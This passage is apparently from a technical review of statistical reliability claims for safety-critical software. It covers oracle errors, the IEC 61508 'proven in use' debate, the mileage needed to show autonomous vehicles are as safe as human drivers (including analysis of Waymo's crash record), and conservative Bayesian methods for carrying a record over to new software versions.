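Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the past and future input distributions must be identical, not just similar. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier would leave this mode out of its operating records as irrelevant. A customer whose equipment occasionally produced that combination would then see failures that could not have been predicted from the records, even though the two input distributions differed at only one point.

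People can also be wrong about what counts as an input. In another of their examples, developers had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured assessors that their software had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

### Failures nobody notices

If the oracle misses a fraction m of failures, a system with pfd p shows failures with probability p(1 − m). A failure-free record bounds p(1 − m), so the bound on p is larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − m). If the oracle for the reactor test misses one failure in five, the 4,603 demands support a pfd of only 10⁻³ / 0.8 = 1.25 × 10⁻³, and restoring the 10⁻³ bound takes about 5,750 failure-free demands. An oracle that misses 90% of failures makes the bound ten times larger.

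The errors multiply, so with f = 5 and m = 0.2 the bound is 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 times too low, and the true figure could be 6.25 × 10⁻³.

Testing with no observed failures gives no information about m, the probability that the oracle misses a failure, so m has to be estimated from other evidence. An average m may also be misleading, because an oracle usually misses particular kinds of failure rather than a random share of them. If the programmers and the people who wrote the oracle misread the same requirement, m is 1 for the resulting fault, and no number of tests will expose it. The same applies when the oracle is a human reviewer, a formal specification or an AI model that grades another model's output.

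Ashmore describes a test system whose oracle was an executable formal specification. The system ran 320 cases per second on each processor core, while the software alone could run about a million. At the slower rate, one core would take four hours to run the 4.61 million tests needed for 99% confidence in a failure probability below 10⁻⁶, and would spend most of that time running the oracle.

Ladkin and Littlewood add that one failure can hide another. If a network fault stops a controller's output from reaching a valve, the failure may be logged as a network fault, and nobody will check whether the output was also wrong.

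### Systems that change

Littlewood's advice to count only the failure-free operation since the last fix also applies to updates, because any change can add a fault. Daniels and Tudor make an exception when developers can justify why a change does not invalidate the earlier data. They also limit the reliability claim to the hardware used in the test.

The strict rule leaves little evidence for each version of software with frequent updates. A thousand copies that run continuously for ten years accumulate 87.6 million hours. If nobody changed the software, this would support a failure rate below 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95% confidence. With monthly updates, each version has only 730,000 hours, which supports an upper bound of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 120 times higher.

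Engineers rarely discard the whole record after a change. They argue that the change could not have affected the safety function, or they claim partial credit because they believe the new version is no worse than the old one. Conservative Bayesian methods can make the second argument precise. Martyn, a contributor to the 2013 thread, proposed that a safety assessor should certify after any failure or change whether the safety case still holds. If it does not, the owner would have to assure safety by other means or withdraw the system from service. This would not solve the statistical problem, but it would make someone responsible for the judgement.

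### A small chance that the test was invalid

An assessor can rarely be certain that all of these conditions hold. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test had a flaw, such as a broken oracle, that would have let any system pass.

1. A valid test of 4,603 demands passes a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ only 1% of the time. It always passes a fault-free system, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the fault-free system by 100.
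2. With the 1% doubt, the bad system passes with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 50.
3. A test ten times as long would multiply the odds by 10²⁰ if it were certainly valid. With the doubt, the bad system still passes at least 1% of the time, so the factor stays just below 100.

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1. If an invalid test is equally likely for good and bad systems, the record can raise those odds to at most 900 to 1, or 99.89% confidence. If the whole 1% chance of an invalid test might coincide with a bad system, the limit is 0.9 / 0.91, or 98.9%. This is essentially the limit that Salako and Zhao's formula gives for a system that may be fault-free.

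A limit of 99.89% is enough for many purposes but not for ultra-high reliability. If the remaining 0.11% is the probability that the system fails once in a million hours, it adds 0.0011 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which by itself exceeds aviation's limit for a catastrophic condition. Billions of failure-free hours would not remove this contribution unless the assessor could also reduce the 1%.

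### The dispute over "proven in use"

Suppliers often want to reuse software because it has run for years without trouble. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, calls such software "proven in use", and Annex D of Part 7 gives statistical guidance for judging it. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (2013), Loebl recalled evaluating such a claim for the US nuclear regulator. A company and its partner wanted to put their software in new reactors because it had run for four or five decades with no failures.

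Annex D tabulates the failure-free history that each safety integrity level (SIL) requires. In Daniels and Tudor's reproduction of the table, SIL 4, the strictest level, needs 460,000 failure-free demands at 99% confidence, whereas Ladkin and Littlewood give 46,000. SIL 4 covers pfds from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and 460,000 demands are enough to demonstrate 10⁻⁵, while 46,000 demonstrate only 10⁻⁴. The reproduced table also appears to have a misprint. For the lowest level of continuous operation, it lists 460,000 hours at 99% confidence but 3 million at 95%, although higher confidence requires more hours. The first figure should be 4.6 million.

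Littlewood called the annex "messy and incoherent", and he and Ladkin wrote their paper to spell out the annex's assumptions. Assessors had told them that many developers wanted to "put in the numbers" and read off a SIL. In their example, a client has 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, more than twice what SIL 3 requires at 99% confidence. But the operating system keeps internal state from start-up to shutdown, so everything it receives in between counts as one long input. Such a sequence is unlikely ever to recur exactly, and Ladkin and Littlewood could not see how anyone would show that future use had the same distribution of inputs.

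The standard sets numerical reliability targets for its SILs, but Ladkin and Littlewood note that it does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets them. It recommends development methods instead. Ladkin (2013) reported that the German national committee considered the standard's "proven in use" criteria inappropriate, and that many of the standard's maintainers were also dissatisfied.

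Some engineers reject the statistical approach more broadly. When a participant in the 2013 thread suggested that a developer had merely assumed that successful hours could justify safety, Ladkin replied that the argument was well established and that assessors had used it for emergency systems in English nuclear plants. Nancy Leveson, who worked on the experiment on separately written programs, disputed this.

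Daniels and Tudor gave the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing and then fail the next day, despite what they called "a high degree of confidence" that it was correct. Ladkin answered that the date is an input, and that no statistical model gives confidence about an untested input. The arithmetic supports him: by the rule of three, 35,040 failure-free hours rule out only failure rates above about one in 11,700 hours, and this program fails about once in 35,000 hours.

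The inference would be even more misleading for a fleet. A thousand copies would accumulate 35 million failure-free hours in the same four years, apparently supporting a failure rate below one in 11 million hours, and then all fail on the same day. Their hours were not independent evidence, because every copy had run through the same dates.

The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Ladkin accepts that nobody can simply look up a number in Annex D, and Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple interlock that keeps no internal state. *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) returns to the objection that deterministic software cannot have a failure probability, and distinguishes determinism from predictability. In practice, the two sides disagree about how often real systems meet the model's conditions. Reactor protection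 systems often can meet them, but a reused operating system almost never does.

Daniels and Tudor prefer formal methods and the aviation software standard DO-178C. To support the standard, they cite nearly 30 years in which nobody attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. This argument also relies on a service record, and that record combines many programs, versions and uses that nobody has shown to be comparable.

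## How many miles an autonomous vehicle must drive

A fatal crash is hard to overlook, so testing a driverless car avoids one problem from the last section. The other problems remain, because its software changes often and the car may later drive on roads unlike those it was tested on.

The reliability target for an autonomous vehicle is much easier to meet than aviation's. In the United States, 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013 over about 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. This rate is 270 times the limit for a catastrophic condition in an airliner and slightly too high to count as ultra-high reliability.

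In their 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which covers 100 × 24 × 365 × 25 = 21.9 million miles a year.

### No worse than human drivers

The shortest possible test is one in which nobody dies. By the rule of three, with miles in place of demands, the distance needed for 95% confidence is

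2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

The test fleet would need to drive for 12.5 years. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, it would need to drive 64 million miles, and at 99% confidence it would need to drive 422 million.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. That record supports only an upper bound of 230 deaths per 100 million miles, about 210 times the rate for human drivers.

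### Measuring the rate to within 20%

Any real fleet will eventually be involved in deaths, and people may want to know its actual rate. Suppose the fleet has x deaths in n miles. Chance alone moves such a count by about √x, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly x ± 1.96√x. As a fraction of x, the margin is 1.96 / √x. Setting it to 0.2 gives

x = (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths

A fleet as safe as human drivers would reach 96 deaths after 96 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 8.8 billion miles, which would take the test fleet 400 years. The required number of deaths does not depend on how safe the fleet is, so a fleet with half the death rate would have to drive twice as far.

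### Showing a 20% improvement

Now suppose the fleet's true rate is 20% below the human one, at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Testers declare it safer if the upper confidence bound, (x + 1.645√x) / n, is below 1.09 per 100 million. Kalra and Paddock first solved for the distance at which the expected result just meets this condition:

n = 0.872 × 10⁻⁸ × (1.645 / (0.218 × 10⁻⁸))² ≈ 5 billion miles

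A fleet that drove this far would pass only about half the time, because its death count is as likely to be above the expected number as below it. To raise the chance of passing to 80%, testers add 0.842 to the 1.645, which increases the required distance to 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years. Over that distance the fleet would have about 99 deaths, compared with 124 for human drivers.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a press account of the RAND report, quoted 225 years, which matches 5 billion miles (its "500 billion" is evidently a slip). The report's summary table gives 11 billion miles and 500 years.

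The formula relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when testers expect more than 30 failures. For large improvements it gives impossible answers. If the fleet is 80% safer, it asks for 177 million miles, although even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. Working directly with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, avoids this:

| True improvement over human drivers | RAND formula | Direct calculation |
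|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion miles | 223 billion |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 0.18 billion | 0.58 billion |

In the last row, human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average over 578 million miles and would have a 5% chance of causing two or fewer. The safer fleet would average 1.3 deaths and have an 87% chance of causing two or fewer. Small improvements are as impractical to demonstrate as Kalra and Paddock said, but a big commercial fleet could demonstrate a very large one.

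### Injuries and crashes

The required mileage is inversely proportional to how often the outcome occurs. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries for every 1.09 deaths, so every injury figure in the RAND report is about 70 times smaller:

| What testers want to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
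| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. In testimony to Congress titled *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) suggested allowing a small number of unconventional vehicles first and raising the limit once they had proved safe in use.

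### Supervised and driverless miles

A trained operator sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, for almost all of Google's 1.3 million miles, so those miles measure the safety of the car and operator together. If the operator prevents 99 out of 100 deaths that the car would have caused, one death per 500 million supervised miles corresponds to one per 5 million unsupervised miles, or 18 times the human rate. The number of deaths the operator prevented cannot be determined from the mileage alone.

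Tesla's driver-assistance system requires the driver to watch the road, so its customers' miles with it are supervised. Only miles driven with nobody responsible for taking over can be used directly in the RAND calculation. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Chen and Shladover treated Uber drivers, supervised autonomous vehicles, driverless Waymo cars and driverless Cruise cars as four separate groups when they compared crash rates in San Francisco.

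### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, publishes its crash data. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that this total is growing by about 50 million miles a quarter, nine times the pace of RAND's test fleet. Most of these miles come from commercial service, so the cars drove them after their release to the public.

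Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes:

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

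These differences are much too large to be due to chance. Even with three crashes in the last row, the 95% upper bound is 7.75 / 58, or 13% of the human rate.

Peer-reviewed papers support the pattern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and that a later paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The later paper found an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Both peer-reviewed papers use Waymo's own methods for comparing its cars with human drivers.

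The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published a separate study in July 2026. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the study covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher.

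### What the mileage shows about deaths

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's fleet has been involved in at least one. According to *Data*, a newspaper article on Waymo's crashes in Phoenix, federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

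Those reports cover only one year. Waymo's count of three crashes with serious injury or death limits the number of fatal crashes to three, apart from any for which it has not obtained a police report or which its comparison excludes. The result depends heavily on the number of deaths:

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound, per 100 million miles | Chance of doing this well at the human rate | Miles needed to bring the bound to 1.09 |
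|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 5% | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 21% | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 43% | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 66% | 711 million |

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had at most one death over the same distance about one time in five. The record of one death fits a fleet that is far safer than human drivers, but it does not rule out one that is 60% more dangerous. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to report on deaths separately.

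At 50 million miles a quarter, a fleet that has had one death would reach 435 million miles in spring 2027 if there are no more deaths. Each further death would add about nine months. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take at least 44 years at this pace.

### Whether injuries can stand in for deaths

The death rate is the rate of injury crashes multiplied by the average number of deaths per injury crash. An 82% reduction in injury crashes means an 82% reduction in deaths only if that average is the same for Waymo as for human drivers. If Waymo's injury crashes were 5.6 times as deadly as human drivers', the two death rates would be about equal.

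The published data suggest the opposite. The reduction is larger for serious injuries than for all injuries. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction is only 48%, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%. eWeek reports that 27% of fatal crashes happen at intersections. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

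That study started from crashes that humans had caused, so it could not reveal a new kind of fatal mistake. A design fault could also kill someone without first causing small collisions on city streets, for example if it made a car fail to recognize a closed freeway lane. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although *Data* found no federal report of a Phoenix crash related to one. Injury rates on surface streets are good evidence about the kinds of deaths that human drivers already cause there, but much weaker evidence about freeways and unfamiliar failures.

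Engineers can still use such evidence as prior knowledge, which reduces the miles they need.

### Which human drivers to compare with

The choice of benchmark can change the result by a factor of several. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets that Waymo uses and 1.95 on those in Phoenix. Waymo therefore excludes freeways and weights each area by how much its cars drive there. It cannot adjust for time of day, because public data on human mileage are annual averages.

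The death calculation above does not include the same adjustment. The national figure of 1.09 includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles. If the right figure for city streets were half as high, every mileage in the table would double. Kalra and Paddock also noted that the national rate changes over time and was 1.73 in 1994.

National statistics count a collision between two cars as one crash. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles driven. A company that counts every crash involving its cars should compare its rate with the second figure, because the first would make an average fleet look 1.8 times worse than it is. For the same reason, a benchmark of 1.09 is probably somewhat too strict for a fleet that counts every death in crashes involving its cars.

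Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on traffic as it is, and points to insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, analysed with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

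Those percentages imply that recent models have only about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so vehicle age explains little of the difference. Comparing against recent models does not address the complaint about distracted drivers, and Waymo says it lacks mileage data for sober, attentive drivers.

Companies must report any contact that causes damage or injury, while many human crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for injury crashes using a federal estimate that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage there.

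Empty cars further complicate the comparison with human drivers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to everyone involved, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The equal 82% reductions for airbag deployments and injuries support that answer, but empty miles could matter more for deaths, since a human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be killed.

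### Miles from older software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025), an engineer who specializes in the subject, argued that every software update or change in the environment could invalidate the earlier experience. He added that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, and that an average can hide risks concentrated on particular people or situations.

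Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study features such as emergency braking. Recent miles make up most of Waymo's total because its fleet has grown quickly. Waymo says it decides whether each new version is ready through a separate process, which it calls its safety framework and safety case.

How much this matters depends on the outcome being measured. If only the latest 50 million miles counted and nobody had died in them, the upper bound would be 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. If those miles also had no crashes with serious injury or death, the upper bound for such crashes would be 0.06 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. With a new version every month, that bound would be 0.18, barely below the human rate.

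Pooled data can show whether the fleet has been safer than human drivers so far, but not whether the current version is, although the published figures allow a rough check. In Phoenix, Waymo had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles over its first 68.6 million miles, to December 2025, and 0.56 over its first 92.1 million, to June 2026. Those rates imply about 40 crashes by the first date and 52 by the second, so the 23.5 million miles in between had about 12, or 0.5 per million. Twelve crashes are too few to show that the newer software is better, but if the rate had doubled there would have been about 27. The fleet has had too few deaths to compare one period with another in the same way.

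## Conservative Bayesian claims for autonomous vehicles

The mileage calculations in the last section use only road data. Developers also know how they built the car, how it behaved in simulation and what checks its safety systems passed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to combine such knowledge with road miles, even when the road record includes deaths. In 2020 Zhao and colleagues extended the method to cars that get new software or move to a new city.

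### Fewer miles for a confident assessor

The assessor states two beliefs about the car's death rate per mile:

- With confidence θ, the rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε that the developers aimed for.
- The rate is certainly no lower than a floor, because a tyre or engine failure on a highway could kill someone even if the software were perfect.

In the main example, the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, or 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, and the floor on the death rate is 10⁻¹⁵. The company wants 95% confidence that its car is at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

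If nobody has died, the floor has no effect. The worst-case prior puts θ at the goal and the rest of the belief just above the human rate, as in the earlier calculations for a confidence bound. For θ = 90%:

1. The odds that the car meets the claim start at 9 to 1.
2. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11.
3. The distance needed is ln(2.11) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 69 million miles.

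RAND's classical calculation needs 275 million. The saving depends on θ:

| Confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor with 95% prior confidence needs no road test, because the prior alone supports the claim. An assessor with less than about 50% prior confidence needs more miles than RAND's method requires.

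The saving also shrinks as the claim gets closer to the goal. To show that the car is 75 times safer than human drivers, CBI with θ = 90% and the classical method both need about 21 billion death-free miles. For stronger claims, CBI needs more miles than the classical method.

The method is more practical for vehicles with modest reliability targets, such as farm machines in fenced-off areas. If the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000, CBI with θ = 90% needs about 830 failure-free miles, compared with 3,000 for the classical method.

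### What one death costs

After a death, the worst-case prior puts the favourable belief at the floor instead of the goal, because a car that safe would hardly ever have killed anyone. For one death and θ = 90%:

1. The odds start at 9 to 1, as before.
2. A death is 10.9 million times less likely on any given mile for a car at the floor than for one at the human rate. The odds fall to 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.
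3. To bring them back to 19 to 1, the death-free miles must multiply them by 23 million. This takes ln(23 million) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 1.56 billion miles.

The single death has raised the requirement from 69 million miles to 1.56 billion, while the classical requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million. Most of the difference comes from the floor:

| Floor, in deaths per mile | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
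|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 69 million miles | 1.56 billion | 3.04 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 69 million | 0.92 billion | 1.77 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 69 million | 0.50 billion | 0.94 billion |
| Classical method | 275 million | 0.44 billion | 0.58 billion |

A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ seems much too low if the company counts every death in crashes involving its cars, because no car could achieve that rate while other drivers can still run into it. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so at that rate a fleet that did all of their driving would have about one death every 330 years.

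Waymo's record of 271.3 million miles shows how much the choice of floor matters. If an assessor had started with the same 90% belief and nobody had died, they would now have 99.4% confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. With one death, their confidence would be 61% for a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, 1.6% for 10⁻¹² and 0.002% for 10⁻¹⁵. Hardly anyone would accept the last figure, because it assumes that a good car is almost incapable of a fatal crash. An assessor who disagrees with that assumption can state how likely the rate is to be far below the goal, which limits how much belief the worst case can put near the floor.

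Zhao and colleagues also compared CBI with complete priors, again for 95% confidence:

| Method | One death, claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 43 deaths, claim of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 1.15 billion miles | 6.4 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.95 billion | 6.3 billion |
| CBI, θ = 90% | 3.9 billion | 79 billion |

At Waymo's current pace, 79 billion miles would take nearly 400 years. The classical figures in the original table, 243 million and 4.97 billion miles, are the distances at which the observed death rate equals the claimed rate, so comparing them with the CBI figures exaggerates how much more driving CBI requires. For the 95% upper bound to equal the claimed rate, the classical method needs about the same distance as Bayesian inference with a flat prior.

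Zhao and colleagues considered a company that attributes its first death to bad luck and asks to continue testing the same car. If the death came just after the 69 million miles, the company would have to drive another 1.49 billion without a death. It would be more likely to change the software, and it is unclear how much evidence the old miles would provide about the new version.

### Carrying a record over to a new version

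The IEC 61508 standard accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) argues that this may be too strict, since small changes rarely ruin reliability. Some regulators accept looser comparisons. American medical devices can get simplified approval if they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety "at least equivalent".

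Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, expressed such judgements as a no-worse-than belief, a confidence φ that the new system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than the old one's. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% sure that an old protection system's pfd is at most 10⁻³, and 90% sure that its replacement is no worse. The two doubts might not overlap, so the assessor can be only 89% sure that the replacement's pfd is at most 10⁻³. Before any tests, the replacement's worst-case expected pfd is 0.11. After 1,000 failure-free demands on the new system this falls to 1.04 × 10⁻³, but it can never fall below 10⁻³, because the assessor has expressed no confidence that the old system's pfd was lower than that. If the assessor also thinks there is a 50% chance that the old system was fault-free,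 10,000 failure-free demands reduce the worst-case expected pfd to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵.

Littlewood and colleagues showed that using the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. In an example with an average pfd of about 10⁻³ and 100,000 failure-free demands on the new system, this prior gives an expected pfd of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, while the worst case is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. The old distribution gives some probability to pfds so high that tests would soon reveal them. If the old system was that bad, the new one could be better and still be unsafe, with a pfd just low enough to pass the tests.

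For cars, the 2020 theorem covers a company that has tested in city A and wants to operate in city B, or that has replaced version A with version B. The assessor has confidence θ that A meets the goal and confidence φ that B is no worse than A. The worst-case prior has three parts:

- a belief of φ + θ − 1 that A and B are both exactly at the goal;
- a belief of 1 − θ that both are just above the human rate;
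- a belief of 1 − φ that A is at the floor but B is just above the human rate.

With θ = 90% and 69 million death-free miles in A, the miles needed in B for 95% confidence are:

| No-worse-than confidence φ | Death-free miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 72 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

An assessor who had 90% direct confidence that B met the goal would need 69 million miles in B, without any record from A. The record from A therefore saves miles only if φ, the confidence that B is no worse than A, is above about 95%. A lower φ helps only an assessor who lacks such direct confidence in B.

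More driving in A removes the belief that both are bad, but not the belief that A is excellent and B is not. The old record is enough by itself only if 19 times the remaining doubt is less than the favourable belief, or 19 × (1 − φ) < φ − 0.1, which requires φ to be above 95.5%. With φ = 99%, about 93 million miles in A are enough.

Frequent updates quickly use up this margin. If an assessor is 99% sure that each update makes the car no worse, the 1% doubts could add up to 4% after four updates and 5% after five. From the fifth update onwards, the original record, however long, cannot support the claim without new miles.

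Salako and colleagues also considered an assessor who has 90% confidence in each version separately. They rounded the human rate to 10⁻⁸ and the goal to 10⁻¹⁰. At these values, a single version needs 75.5 million death-free miles. If the old version has already driven that far and φ is 95%, the new one needs 51 million by their formulas. An old record of about 460 million miles reduces this to 17 million. If φ is only 80%, the new version needs 88 million, more than the 75.5 million it would need with no old record.

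### An example with a change of season

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to one car in one city as winter turns to summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the probability of failure per driving scenario is at most 10⁻⁴ in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The claim is that the summer probability is at most 10⁻³. The car has handled 200 summer scenarios without failing.

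They report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raise confidence in the claim from 0.844 to about 0.899 and replace only about 120 summer scenarios. These figures are inconsistent. Another 120 summer scenarios would multiply the odds by e^(0.0009 × 120), or 1.11, and raise confidence only from 0.844 to 0.858. Reaching 0.899 would take about 550.

Both confidence levels also appear too high for a worst case. With no winter record, an assessor could place 80% belief at 10⁻⁴ and 20% just above 10⁻³. After 200 successes, these beliefs have weights of 0.784 and 0.164, so the confidence is 82.7%. For the longer record, the following prior satisfies all the stated beliefs. The last column multiplies each belief by the chance of passing all 1,200 scenarios.

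| Belief | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability | Weight after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.621 |
| 10% | 0 | just above 10⁻³ | 0.082 |
| 10% | just above 10⁻³ | just above 10⁻³ | 0.030 |
| 10% | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

The confidence is 0.621 / (0.621 + 0.082 + 0.030) = 84.7%. The true worst-case confidence cannot be higher, so 89.9% is not a conservative bound. Salako and colleagues' formula also gives 84.7%. On these figures, the 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence by two percentage points and replace about 160 summer scenarios.

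The gain is small because winter driving says nothing against the second row, in which the car is perfect in winter and unsafe in summer. If winter evidence could remove the third row without affecting the first, confidence would still be only 89.3%. In fact, confidence peaks and then falls:

| Failure-free winter scenarios | Worst-case confidence, with 200 in summer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.7% |
| 1 | 80.7% |
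| 1,000 | 84.7% |
| 2,200 | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 75.5% |

The fall after one winter scenario comes from the last row of the prior, where the car always fails in winter. That row had supported the summer claim, and a single winter success rules it out. The later fall happens because a car that fails once in 10,000 scenarios becomes less likely to have a clean record as the record grows, while a perfect winter car would always have one.

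The stated beliefs allow for a car that is flawless in winter and unsafe in summer, though few assessors would believe in one. Salako and colleagues tried several forms of no-worse-than belief, including one in which φ is the same within each of three ranges of the old system's failure probability. Under every form, a long enough old record eventually lowered confidence. For the city example with φ = 99%, the old record would stop being enough only after about 14 billion miles. For an assessor with weaker targets, confidence could peak during ordinary testing.

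### Expanding a fleet in stages

Companies cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles before they put cars on the road, but they can begin with a few cars and add more as the record grows. Bishop and colleagues analysed this approach mathematically in 2022. Each safe period increases confidence enough to justify a somewhat larger one.

The worst-case bound on future survival, from the section on fault-free systems, shows how such a schedule could work. Suppose a regulator allows each new stage only if the chance that the fleet causes no deaths during it is at least 99%. The fleet starts with 1 million death-free miles, and the regulator wants it to reach 275 million.

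| Prior confidence that the car has no fatal design fault | Largest next stage, as a share of miles so far | Stages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7% | about 155 |
| 90% | 29% | 22 |
| 99% | no limit | 1 |

Even with the accumulated miles, the prior belief still determines how fast the fleet can grow. The 1% limit also applies to each stage separately, so with 90% prior confidence, the chance of a death during the 22 stages could be almost 10%.

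Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers in the first cities bear this risk before there is much evidence that the car is safe, while people in later cities benefit from what the company learns. Staging the rollout still reduces the total harm if the car is bad. A car five times as dangerous as human drivers would cause its first death after about 18 million miles on average. If the regulator then stopped the fleet, we would expect about one death, compared with 15 if the company drove all 275 million miles. The public would lose most of this protection if the company blamed the death on bad luck and kept driving.

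Each stage also has to use the same car. If the software changes between stages, the regulator can count the earlier miles only with a belief that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the doubts add up again.

### What could justify the beliefs

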